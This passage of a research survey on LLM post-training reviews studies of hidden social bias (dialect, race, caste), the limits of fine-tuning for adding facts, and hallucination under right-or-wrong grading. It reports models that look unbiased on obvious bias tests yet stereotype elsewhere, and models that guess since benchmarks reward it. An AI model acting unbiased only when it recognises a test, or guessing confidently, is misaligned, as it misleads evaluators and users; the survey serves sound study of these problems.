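| Race, good and bad | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Age, good and bad | 0.00 | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.71 |
| Disability, good and bad | 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| Gender, science and arts | 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.10 | 0.59 |
| Gender, career and family | 0.14 | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.78 |
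| Gender, occupations | 0.26 | 0.97 | 0.53 | 0.89 |

One comparison in these results doesn't fit the idea that post-training suppresses explicit bias. The 405B Instruct model's explicit scores average 0.21, well above its base model's 0.03. If both figures cover the same six stereotypes, the post-trained model agreed with stereotypes more often than the base model.

### How much the forced choice explains

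The main objection to the implicit tests is that they offer no neutral answer. On the explicit test, a model can choose "neutral" instead of endorsing a stereotype. On the word test, it has to put a name after a word like "wedding" unless it refuses, and the models Bai and colleagues tested never refused.

Chance also produces different scores on Zhao and colleagues' two tests. In their implicit test, the model sees ten names, five from each group, and picks two to fill the blanks in a sentence that pairs one name with "good" and the other with "bad". Two random picks match the stereotype with probability

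$$\frac{5}{10}\times\frac{5}{9} \approx 0.28,$$

or 0.5 if the model always takes one name from each group. GPT-4o's 0.37 for race is therefore close to what guessing would produce, and the contrast with its explicit score of 0.01 is weak evidence of hidden racism. Chance can't explain the scores for occupations, which were between 0.73 and 1.00 in all six post-trained models. It may explain part of the trend with scale, since a small base model that doesn't understand the task would answer more or less at random.

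Forcing a choice can also make a slight preference look like a strong one. Suppose a model gives Julia a probability of 51% and Ben 49% after every home word, and the reverse after every office word. Its expected score on the word test is 0.02 if it samples its answers, but 1 if it always gives the most probable answer. Zhao and colleagues used the most probable answers, so their scores measure how consistent a preference is, but not how strong.

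Some associations are also accurate. Zhao and colleagues used US labour statistics to pair occupations that employ mostly men with ones that employ mostly women, and a model that has learned this pattern will tend to match names accordingly. The computer scientist Jessica Hullman (2024), in *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?*, argues that we want models to keep many such associations, including knowledge of historical facts and of the stereotypes themselves. In her view, fine-tuning only changes how a model responds to inputs like those it was trained on, so it is unsurprising that researchers can find other prompts that bring out the old associations. Since researchers have no agreed way to choose the prompts, they can easily find a large effect. She suggests giving more weight to tasks that people are likely to use models for, such as ranking job applicants.

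### Decisions about people

Bai and colleagues included tasks closer to this. In one, the model writes short profiles of Julia and Ben, a married couple, and recommends which should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. The eight models made biased decisions for 19 of 21 stereotypes, though the bias was weaker than on the word test. GPT-4, for instance, tended to recommend applicants with African, Asian, Hispanic or Arabic names for clerical work and those with Caucasian names for supervisor positions. The models refused 20% of these tasks.

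These decisions also force a comparison. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), a preprint of the study, removed the comparison by describing one person and asking GPT-4 a yes-or-no question. Bias shrank but didn't disappear. GPT-4 approved of women studying science 91% of the time and of women studying humanities 100% of the time. So the comparison accounts for much of the measured bias, but people who use a model to choose between applicants are asking for that kind of comparison.

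The preprint also reports that scores on the word test predict decisions. The odds of a discriminatory decision were about 2.7 times as high at the maximum score as at a neutral one. But GPT-4 did both tasks in a single prompt, so part of the link may come from the model staying consistent with what it had just written.

A study of dialect provides the strongest answer to the objection about forced choices. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) showed models short texts in African American English or Standardized American English and asked about the writer. Many of the texts were tweets paired with translations that had the same meaning, and the prompts never mentioned race. The models chose from the same options for both dialects, so the format alone can't produce a difference between them.

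In hypothetical trials where this text was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of speakers of African American English and 62.1% of speakers of the standard dialect. When asked to choose between life and death for someone who had committed murder, they chose death for 27.7% of speakers of African American English and 22.8% of speakers of the standard dialect. They also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. Texts in Appalachian English or with random errors didn't produce the same stereotypes, so a general bias against nonstandard English doesn't adequately explain the results.

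Hofmann and colleagues studied the effect of training by comparing GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. They rated the adjectives each model associated most strongly with African Americans on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

| How race entered the prompt | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Named openly | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Only through dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

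The improvement was large when the prompt named race, but the change for dialect was well within what chance could produce. Each average covers only nine prompts, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed. The two models also differ in more than human feedback. Larger models were also less prejudiced when the prompt named race but more prejudiced about dialect, which matches the trend in Zhao and colleagues' results.

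Hofmann and colleagues blame the training data. Developers know about open racism and train against it, but common human-feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. Their account is closer to the training-signal explanation than to the surface one, because it implies that better examples might help.

Post-training may sometimes reduce bias even when the prompt doesn't ask about it. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) had 77 models complete open sentences such as "We are…", which don't force a choice between groups. Nearly all the base models favoured their own group and disparaged others, but only some of the post-trained models did.

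### Black as a race and black as a colour

In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) propose a mechanism for the gap between explicit and implicit bias. They compared Llama 3 70B before and after post-training on 9,232 prompts that link "black" and "white" to words about negativity, guilt and weapons. Each prompt had an explicit and an implicit version, closely matched in wording and length. On the explicit prompts, agreement with the stereotype fell from 49.6% before post-training to 8.1% after. On the implicit prompts, the share of negative words assigned to "black" rose from 64.1% to 91.4%, where an unbiased model would score 50%.

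Their explanation is that post-training made the model less likely to read "black" and "white" as races when the context is ambiguous. If the model doesn't represent race, nothing triggers the caution it learned in training. This would differ from the fine-tuned chat models that Cao and colleagues studied, in which recognition of harm survived but its link to refusal weakened.

To test this, Sun and colleagues took the internal state of the smaller Llama 3 8B at the words "black" and "white" and copied it into a new prompt, which asked whether a masked word referred to race or colour. They then measured how much the copied state raised the probability of each answer:

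$$r_{\text{blind}} = \Delta P_{\text{colour}} - \Delta P_{\text{race}}.$$

A positive score means that the model's state represents the words more as colours than as races. For implicit prompts, the post-trained model scored 0.188, almost the same as when the prompt stated that the words were colours (0.189). The base model scored −0.022, so it did not strongly favour either meaning. The post-trained model can still represent race when the context is clear, since it scored −0.345 for names associated with Black and white people.

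They then made the post-trained 8B model more aware of race. Copying in internal states from a prompt that labelled "black and white" as race reduced implicit bias from 97.3% to 71.2%. Copying worked best in the early layers and had almost no effect after layer 18. Fine-tuning on 431 examples that treated the two words as races reduced implicit bias further, to 42.3% when it changed only the first 20 layers and to 58.7% when it changed only the last 12. The early-layer version also reduced agreement with stereotypes from 61.1% to 11.5%. Fine-tuning all the layers reduced agreement to 0.5%, but the model failed to give a clear answer 16.8% of the time, up from 0.7%.

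That 61.1% is a problem for the explanation. The gap between explicit and implicit bias appeared in the 70B model, but Sun and colleagues looked for its cause in the 8B model, which agreed with most of the stereotypes when asked directly. Race-blindness therefore isn't making the smaller model look unbiased on explicit questions while it remains implicitly biased.

It's also debatable whether the implicit result is racial bias. Many English phrases unrelated to people use "black" for bad things and "white" for good ones, and guns are often black. When Sun and colleagues replaced the two color words with names like DeShawn and Jake, the post-trained 70B model's bias fell from 91.4% to 38.5%, below the neutral 50%. Bai and colleagues likewise found much weaker associations for African names than for the word "black", and Zhao and colleagues' near-chance race scores came from names. Sun and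 colleagues count an association as biased whenever someone could plausibly read it as racial. That is a reasonable standard for a chatbot's output, but a poor guide to how the chatbot would treat job applicants of different races.

### Bias when the model reasons first

If the model is biased partly because it doesn't detect stereotypes, having it reason before answering might help. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) ran the word test on 15 stereotypes with and without reasoning.

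| Model | Score without reasoning | Score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The Claude result is the most informative because it compares one model with its reasoning on and off. The GPT row compares two different models. Llama has no reasoning mode, so Apsel and Jones told it to think step by step.

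They repeated the test with words that have no connection to social groups. "Cause" and "restore" are neutral, but people mostly cause bad things and restore good ones, and the models' answers reflected this. Reasoning made no significant difference, so it doesn't remove associations in general. A likely explanation is that some models apply the values they learned in post-training when they detect that a task involves a stereotype. Reasoning helped most with race and guilt, where the stereotype is obvious, and least with skin tone and weight, where words like "dark" and "thin" have many ordinary uses. This pattern, which comes from models other than Llama 3 8B, fits that explanation.

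A model that recognises the test may still be biased when the situation is less familiar.

### Seven tasks, nine kinds of bias

In *Redirected, Not Removed*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave seven newer models seven tasks covering nine kinds of bias, including caste, accent and political affiliation. The researchers work for Enkrypt AI, which sells AI security products. Their score is the share of scorable answers, excluding refusals, that were stereotyped.

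| Model | Decision | Plausibility | Essay | Completion | Fill-in | Continuation | Roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.91 | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.26 | 0.89 |
| Grok-4.1-fast, reasoning | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.33 | 0.96 |
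| Kimi-K2 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.98 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.26 | 0.63 |

Kumar and colleagues classify the decision and plausibility tasks as explicit and the last four as implicit. They conclude that safety training suppresses bias where a prompt looks like a bias test but leaves it intact elsewhere. The scores don't fit that division very well, since four of the seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini, showed more stereotyping on average in the explicit tasks than in the implicit ones.

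The task format predicts the scores better. In the decision task, the model must choose between two people in one word, such as which of them should eat with the village elders, and nearly every answer that Kumar and colleagues could score was stereotyped. The result was the same in the fill-in task, where the model chooses from several castes to say who was "pure and sacred". In the continuation task, the model picks the most logical next event from a stereotyped option, a neutral one and an irrelevant one. Scores on this task ranged from 0.15 to 0.38, and random choice would give 0.33. So when these models had a neutral option, they mostly chose it.

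Other details of the tasks also affect the scores. The roles prompt is an instruction to assign people to jobs "based on common societal perceptions", which is close to a request for stereotypes. GPT-OSS-120B's perfect 1.00 on decisions is based on 136 scored answers, though the task has 2,478 prompts. Reasoning didn't help Grok on the roles task, where its score rose from 0.89 to 0.96.

The refusals give clearer evidence that training is selective. On fill-in prompts about race, models refused 13.6% of the time when the description was negative and 3.4% when it was positive. For caste, the rates were 8.7% and 1.0%. So the models were more reluctant to call a low-status group polluted than to call a high-status group pure, although both answers rank the groups in the same order.

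Bias was also generally stronger on subjects that researchers test less often. Caste had an average score of 0.73 and only one published benchmark, by Kumar and colleagues' count. Race scored 0.61 with seven benchmarks, and religion scored 0.58 with four. Gender is a partial exception, scoring 0.65 despite having eight. This pattern would arise if developers mainly train against the biases that people measure, but other differences between the subjects could also explain it, such as how Western the training data is.

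Implicit bias may be less resistant to training than it looks. Training on harmlessness data left it about the same in Zhao and colleagues' models, but fine-tuning on 431 examples aimed at one ambiguity cut it by more than half in Sun and colleagues' model. The same fine-tuning also reduced biased answers to BBQ questions about Black and white people from 46.5% to 26.4%, so the effect wasn't confined to the word-pairing task. Sun and colleagues didn't test it on hiring decisions, dialect or other groups.

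## Why does fine-tuning add so little knowledge?

Fine-tuning on 431 examples was enough to change how a model interpreted the words "black" and "white". Teaching a model new facts takes much more training and can damage its knowledge of old ones. Factuality also includes admitting ignorance, which is easier to train than knowledge.

### Known and unknown facts

To measure what new facts do to a model, researchers must first find out which facts are new to it. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested Google's PaLM 2-S base model on short questions built from the Wikidata database. They asked each question with ten different prompts, each containing four random example questions of the same type. For every prompt, they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled ones, for a total of 170 answers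 per question. They used these answers to sort the facts into four categories.

| Category | Most probable answers | Sampled answers | Share of facts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All correct | – | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? |
| MaybeKnown | Some correct | – | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? |
| WeaklyKnown | None correct | Some correct | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? |
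| Unknown | None correct | None correct | 36% | Where is Benedict located? |

A fact is labeled Unknown if the model got it wrong 170 times, but the model could still have it stored. After fine-tuning on other facts, though, the model never got more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions right, so the label seems mostly accurate.

The researchers then built fine-tuning sets of equal size with different shares of Unknown facts. They trained on each set for 50 epochs (passes through the data), by which point the model answered every training question correctly. They also noted the best point in training, which usually came after 5 to 10 epochs. The test questions covered different facts from the training questions, so a change in the test score reflects how training affected the model's existing knowledge.

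The model learned Unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. At the best stopping point, it had learned most of the known examples but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones, and removing the Unknown examples from the training set barely changed the score. After 50 epochs, the Unknown examples had lowered the score substantially, in proportion to their share of the data. Training for 50 epochs on the known examples alone lowered it very little, so the length of training alone doesn't explain the drop.

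A simple regression summarises the pattern. Let $N_{\text{kn}}$ and $N_{\text{unk}}$ be the numbers of known and Unknown training examples the model has learned so far, and $|D|$ the size of the training set. Test accuracy, in per cent, is then roughly

$$36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{kn}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unk}}}{|D|}.$$

The formula accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy ($R^2 = 0.86$). For a training set that is half Unknown, it predicts that learning all the Unknown examples lowers accuracy by 0.5 × 8.3, or about 4.2 points. Measured accuracy with that set fell by about the same amount, from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% after 50 epochs. On types of question that never appeared in training, the coefficients were +3.2 for Known examples and −3.0 for Unknown ones. Learning unfamiliar facts of one type, such as where places are, can therefore make a model less accurate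 on another type, such as who founded a company.

Training on one category at a time shows where the losses fall.

| Trained only on | Test accuracy, stopped early | Test accuracy, 50 epochs | HighlyKnown test facts still correct after 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |

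After 50 epochs of training on Unknown facts alone, the model missed nearly half of the test facts it had previously answered correctly every time. The best training set consisted of facts it had previously answered correctly only some of the time. Training on those improved its recall of other such facts, which suggests that fine-tuning can teach a model to use its knowledge better without adding to it.

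These results all come from one model, released in 2023. Gekhman and colleagues also call the lost answers hallucinations, but they measured factual accuracy, not how often a model guesses when it could have abstained.

### Why new facts damage old ones

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. They trained on 8,000 HighlyKnown facts and 8,000 Unknown ones, and tested on other HighlyKnown facts. For the 1.5B Qwen model, accuracy on these held-out facts reached 93% within the first two epochs, as the model got used to the question format. It then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the Unknown facts. Without the Unknown facts in training, accuracy stayed stable and ended at 95.8%.

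Fine-tuning did add knowledge here. By the end, the model correctly answered 94.6% of the 8,000 new questions, though it had trained on those same questions.

The model may have forgotten the other facts because training on questions it couldn't answer taught it to guess, because it ran out of room, or because the new facts interfered with similar facts it had stored. To separate these possibilities, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model to assign invented places to real countries. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". With a million new facts, the realistic names lowered held-out accuracy by 39 points, while the codes never lowered it by more than 4 points at any scale. The codes take up at least as much room as the names, so a shortage of space is not a good explanation.

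Partly scrambled names fell in between. The table shows the loss from 10,000 new facts and how closely the base model's internal vectors for the new names resembled its vectors for real cities.

| Kind of name | Similarity to real cities | Held-out accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random code | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Two pieces scrambled | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| One piece scrambled | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Realistic | 0.71 | 10.3 |

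A simple model of memory gives the same ordering. Suppose each subject, such as Milan, has a vector $k$, each possible answer has a vector $u$, and the network stores facts by adding up products of the two. One training step on a new subject $j$ with answer $a$ then changes the score of answer $y$ for an old subject $h$ by

$$\Delta s_y(h) \approx \eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_a - \bar{u}\rangle\,\langle k_j, k_h\rangle.$$

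Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar{u}$ is the average answer vector, weighted by the model's current predictions. The last factor measures how similar the two subjects are. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also makes it more likely to place Milan in Greece, while teaching it that Loc_fcfb46ee is in Greece hardly affects its answer for Milan. After enough updates of the first kind, the model favors Greece over Italy as the location of Milan.

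These results are evidence against a general habit of guessing, which should have appeared with the codes too. But the model could have learned to guess only about names that look like the new ones, which would produce much the same pattern.

The proposed remedy is self-distillation. The researchers train for one epoch on known facts only and freeze a copy of the model. They then train on everything, with a KL penalty that keeps the model's predictions close to the frozen copy's. Held-out accuracy fell by about 2 points instead of 15, and the model learned the new facts to within 1.5 points of ordinary training. Penalizing changes to the weights didn't work nearly as well. A simpler option for developers who don't want to add facts is to train only the attention layers (the parts that move information between tokens). The model then learned the question format and just 1% of the new facts,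 and held-out accuracy was 93.1%.

Self-distillation and attention-only training also worked on Alpaca, the general instruction data that consistently weakened refusal. After ordinary SFT on 15,000 Alpaca examples, held-out factual accuracy was 7.4 points below its peak, compared with 1.7 points after self-distillation and 0.9 after attention-only training. Self-distillation did not make the answers less helpful, but attention-only training reduced the gain in helpfulness.

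Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, found a more severe version of the effect in a model with only 44 million parameters. They first trained it on biographies of invented people, with details such as birth date, birthplace and university, and then fine-tuned it on new people. Within a few hundred steps, its knowledge of the original people collapsed, while it learned very little about the new ones. The collapse was worse when there were more new people. Mixing in old biographies helped the model recover but did not prevent the initial drop. Fine-tuning on a subset of the original people did not cause this collapse.

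The order of events differs from that in the larger models, where forgetting kept pace with learning. Zucchet and colleagues think the small model started at a disadvantage because it made confident wrong predictions about people it had never seen and needed many steps to unlearn them. It had also learned only facts about people, all described in the same way, so the new biographies probably overlapped with almost everything it knew. The attention patterns stayed stable throughout, and a toy network without attention reproduced the collapse, which suggests that the damage occurs in the feed-forward layers (the parts that process each token separately).

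### How much information facts contain

Interference explains why new facts are costly. The information explanation is about quantity. Suppose we want a model to learn 100 million unrelated facts, each containing about 10 bits:

$$10^8 \times 10 \text{ bits} = 10^9 \text{ bits} = 125 \text{ megabytes}.$$

Ten bits is a reasonable figure for one fact. Li (2026) points out in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* that a founding year between 1500 and 2025 takes about 9 bits. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) puts one synthetic biography, excluding the name, at 47.6 bits. The pronoun takes one bit, and five independent attributes take an average of 9.3 bits each.

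A rule for when to refuse is far smaller. The URIAL prompt, which made a base model decline most harmful requests, is about 4 kilobytes long, roughly a thirty-thousandth of the size. It can be so short because the model already has the concepts of a harmful request and a polite refusal, and the rule only has to connect them. Unrelated facts have to be learned separately, since knowing when one university was founded is almost no help in predicting when another was.

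Models have room for this much information. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models from scratch on synthetic biographies and estimated that they stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. At 2 bits per parameter, our 100 million facts would fit in 500 million parameters, and a 7B model could hold 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that this exceeds the knowledge in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined.

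*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) got a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter, by training small models on random strings. The lower figure is for answering questions about facts, which is a different task from reciting a random string. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cautions that both figures are for particular dataset sizes and don't show how capacity changes with the amount of data.

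So the limit is more likely to be how many facts fine-tuning can show the model than how many the model can store. Showing a model 100 million facts 100 times each takes 10 billion statements, while Olmo 3 Instruct's SFT used about 2.15 million prompts. Other training text also reduces what the model retains. Allen-Zhu and Li found that when seven-eighths of the training tokens carried no useful facts, a model retained only a twentieth as much useful knowledge, even with 100 exposures per fact. Marking the useful text with a special token raised this to half.

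Reinforcement learning delivers even less. The *TRL documentation* for Hugging Face's widely used training library estimates that the usual algorithms extract roughly one bit per episode. A reward that only marks an answer right or wrong can carry at most one bit. Learning our billion bits would therefore take at least a billion episodes, even if the model happened to try the right answers.

Li provides some evidence that this matters in practice. He tested models on 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. Across 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, a linear fit on the logarithm of the parameter count explained 91% of the variation in accuracy. Newer models were not statistically significantly more accurate than older ones of the same size, although post-training improved a great deal over the same period. Part of the correlation between size and accuracy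 comes from how Li selected the questions, because he dropped those that a weaker reference model answered correctly and a stronger one missed. That filter is less likely to explain the lack of progress over time.

The information argument explains why post-training can't replace pretraining as a source of broad knowledge, but it doesn't explain the trouble with adding a few thousand chosen facts. At 10 bits each, the 8,000 new facts in the experiment by Kaplan and colleagues come to about 10 kilobytes, only two or three times the length of the URIAL prompt. The training data contained all of that information and the model had plenty of room for it, yet ordinary training still lowered accuracy on other facts by 15 points. So the quantity of information is no reason for a company to give up on having a model memorise its product catalogue.

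### Facts that are stored but not recalled

A wrong answer doesn't prove that a model lacks the fact. A model may be able to say which club hosted the first Oasis gig but not which band played its first gig at that club. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to separate missing facts from inaccessible ones. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the passage leading up to it, and as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it, two of them in reverse.

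GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 25% to 33% without reasoning first. Across the 13 models in the study, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had stored but couldn't recall directly.

The definitions make the gap look large, because a fact counts as "stored" after one success but as "known" only after four. Developers also favour Wikipedia as a pretraining source. Even a 1.6-trillion-parameter model was unreliable on the rarest of Li's questions, such as the research field of a computer scientist with a few dozen citations. Frontier models may therefore have stored nearly everything in Wikipedia but still lack most very obscure facts.

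Reasoning surprisingly helps models answer simple factual questions, where there is nothing to work out. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found two causes by editing the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash. When they replaced it with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy on a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% without reasoning. Since the repeated words were meaningless, the extra computation must have helped. Recalling related facts helped further. When the team turned reasoning off and gave the model a short list of facts from its own earlier reasoning, the model kept most of the benefit of reasoning, measured by whether any of several attempts was correct. But if the model invented facts while reasoning, its final answer was more likely to be wrong.

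Post-training can also improve recall directly. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for answering factual questions correctly without reasoning first. The researchers removed any test question that covered the same fact as a training question. The table shows accuracy in per cent for Llama-3.1-8B Instruct.

| Test | Before | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
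|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.5 | 62.4 | 64.4 | 69.9 |
| Natural Questions | 30.2 | 29.5 | 30.5 | 46.4 |
| PopQA | 23.5 | 29.5 | 24.5 | 31.4 |
| SimpleQA | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.1 | 4.7 |

Reinforcement learning raised accuracy by about 27% in relative terms across three model families and the first three tests. SFT raised it much less on the first two tests but nearly as much on PopQA.

The gains came mostly from making correct answers more likely. On Natural Questions, a trained model did as well with one or two attempts as the original did with 16 or 32, and with 256 attempts each, the gap had mostly closed. Training fixed about half of the missed questions that the original model had answered correctly in 9 to 16 of 128 attempts, and between 6% and 13% of those it had never answered correctly in 128 attempts.

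Li, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Gradual Learning*, saw something similar with SFT. They trained two models only on MaybeKnown facts. Afterwards, Qwen2-7B could at least sometimes answer 3.4% of the facts that had tested as Unknown, and Llama 3 8B could answer 8.3%. They suggest that the models inferred these facts from others. It seems at least as likely that the models already stored many of the facts but had great difficulty recalling them, and some of the change is random variation between tests. 21% of Qwen's HighlyKnown facts and 14% of Llama's also dropped to a lower category.

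Some of the apparent improvement in recall is only a change in how answers are phrased. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA, this time with reasoning. Exact matches with the reference answer rose by 27.1 points, but the gain was 9.9 points on a measure that tolerates extra words. On this more lenient measure, the model gained 4.2 points on Natural Questions and 0.6 on SimpleQA. Yang and colleagues had a language model judge answers, which should allow for different phrasings, and found that it agreed well with human graders. When they rewarded exact matches instead, the gain on Natural Questions was only 1.4 to 3.7 points, which they attribute to correct answers too rarely earning a reward.

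The same problem probably explains the failures on SimpleQA. If a model gives the right answer once in 1,000 tries and training samples eight answers at a time, as Ma and Hewitt did, fewer than 1% of those groups contain a right answer to reward.

The extra facts don't seem to come from the training examples. In *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025), reinforcement learning on rare facts helped models produce common facts of other kinds that they couldn't produce before. But reinforcement learning doesn't always improve recall. Olmo 3's final stage, for example, lowered its PopQA scores.

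### Continued pretraining and retrieval

Continued pretraining trains a finished model on large amounts of new text, with the same objective as before. The text can repeat each fact many times in different wordings, which largely avoids the delivery problem. But this method needs a lot of text. O'Brien and colleagues' models, whose training data had been filtered to remove certain topics, resisted learning those topics even when trained on hundreds of millions of tokens about them.

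Continued pretraining also doesn't avoid interference. Zucchet and colleagues tested a small-scale version of it, using new biographies in the same style as the old ones, and replaying old data only partly protected what the model knew. Each group of people did become easier to learn as they kept switching the model to new groups. A large model trained on varied text may suffer less interference than a small one trained only on biographies, and self-distillation might also help, but these experiments don't settle either point.

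Retrieval avoids the storage problem by giving the model the relevant text when it needs it. Post-training only has to teach the model to search and read, a skill that works for any number of facts. With search tools, Olmo 3 Instruct 7B went from failing nearly all SimpleQA questions to answering most of them correctly, an improvement that none of the training methods came close to matching.

A model that finds the right text can still answer wrongly. Even with the news event in the prompt, Raghavendra and colleagues' reasoning-trained model missed more than a quarter of the two-step questions, though it did better than it did after fine-tuning on the events.

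## Can a model be trained to say it does not know?

Developers can change how often a model abstains without teaching it new facts. Some models now rarely give a wrong answer to an obscure question if the prompt invites them to decline, while others that know more still guess almost every time. Abstention on short questions therefore seems to respond to post-training much more readily than knowledge does. But even strong models make many false claims in longer conversations.

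Suppose two models each answer 500 of 1,000 questions correctly. On the other 500, one guesses 90% of the time and gives 450 wrong answers, while the other guesses 5% of the time and gives 25. Both have an accuracy of 50%, but their hallucination rates are 90% and 5%. This difference matters to anyone relying on the answers, because the answers the first model gives are right 53% of the time, compared with 95% for the second.

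### Why rare facts produce errors

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that pretraining produces false answers and that the usual way of grading models causes them to persist.

The pretraining half compares writing true statements with recognising them. Let $V$ be the set of valid statements, $E$ the set of plausible errors, and $\hat p$ the probabilities a base model gives to statements. Now imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements from the training text and half are errors picked at random from $E$. We can use the base model to take this test by accepting any statement to which it gives a probability above $1/|E|$. If $\text{err}$ is how often the model generates errors and $\text{err}_{\text{test}}$ is how often it misjudges an item on the test, then

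$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{test}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

The test can make two kinds of mistake, and both imply that the model generates errors. If the test accepts an error, the model gives that error a fairly high probability and will sometimes write it. If the test rejects a valid statement, then some low-scoring statements are real text the model failed to learn. The model still gives low-scoring statements about the same total probability as they have in real text, and most of it goes to errors because errors far outnumber valid statements in that group.

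The term $\delta$ measures miscalibration as the gap between how often the model generates statements it would accept and how often such statements occur in the training text. Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small, because scaling the probabilities of these statements up or down would reduce the loss if there were a gap.

This bound is strong for birthdays. Each person has one correct birthday and 364 incorrect ones, so $|V|/|E|$ is tiny. If the training text doesn't contain someone's birthday, the model can't do better than chance on the test, so $\text{err}_{\text{test}}$ is about one half and the error rate is close to 100%.

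A fact that appears once is only slightly better off. For arbitrary facts with no pattern to learn, Kalai and colleagues prove that with at least 99% probability,

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta,$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples, $s$ is the share of them whose question appears exactly once with an answer, and $|E_c|$ is the number of possible wrong answers to question $c$. This uses an idea of Alan Turing's. If many of the things in a sample appear only once, there are probably many more that the sample missed altogether. With 100 million birthday examples, 20% of them one-offs, the bound is about 18% minus $\delta$. With 10,000 examples the correction terms are so large that the bound says nothing.

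*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had already derived a bound of this kind, but without prompts or the option of answering "I don't know". A base model given that option would still hallucinate, because it learns to write "I don't know" about as often as people do in the training text, and that has little to do with what the model has learned.

The bound applies only to models that reproduce the distribution of their training text, and post-trained models don't have to. A program with a short list of questions and answers that replied "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate, though it would be a terrible model of ordinary text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, explains that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer, but that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can abstain.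 Post-training already reduces one kind of error, the common misconceptions that a base model copies from its training text.

### What right-or-wrong grading rewards

The other half of the argument is that post-training hasn't removed the guesses because most benchmarks reward guessing. They give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing is the better strategy at any confidence above zero. A model that is 30% confident, for example, earns 0.3 points on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining.

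A penalty for errors changes this. With confidence $p$ and a penalty of $\lambda$ points, a guess earns $p - \lambda(1-p)$ on average, which is positive only if

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score from guessing at 30% confidence | Guessing pays above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0% |
| 1 | −0.4 | 50% |
| 3 | −1.8 | 75% |
| 9 | −6.0 | 90% |

(The paper prints the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

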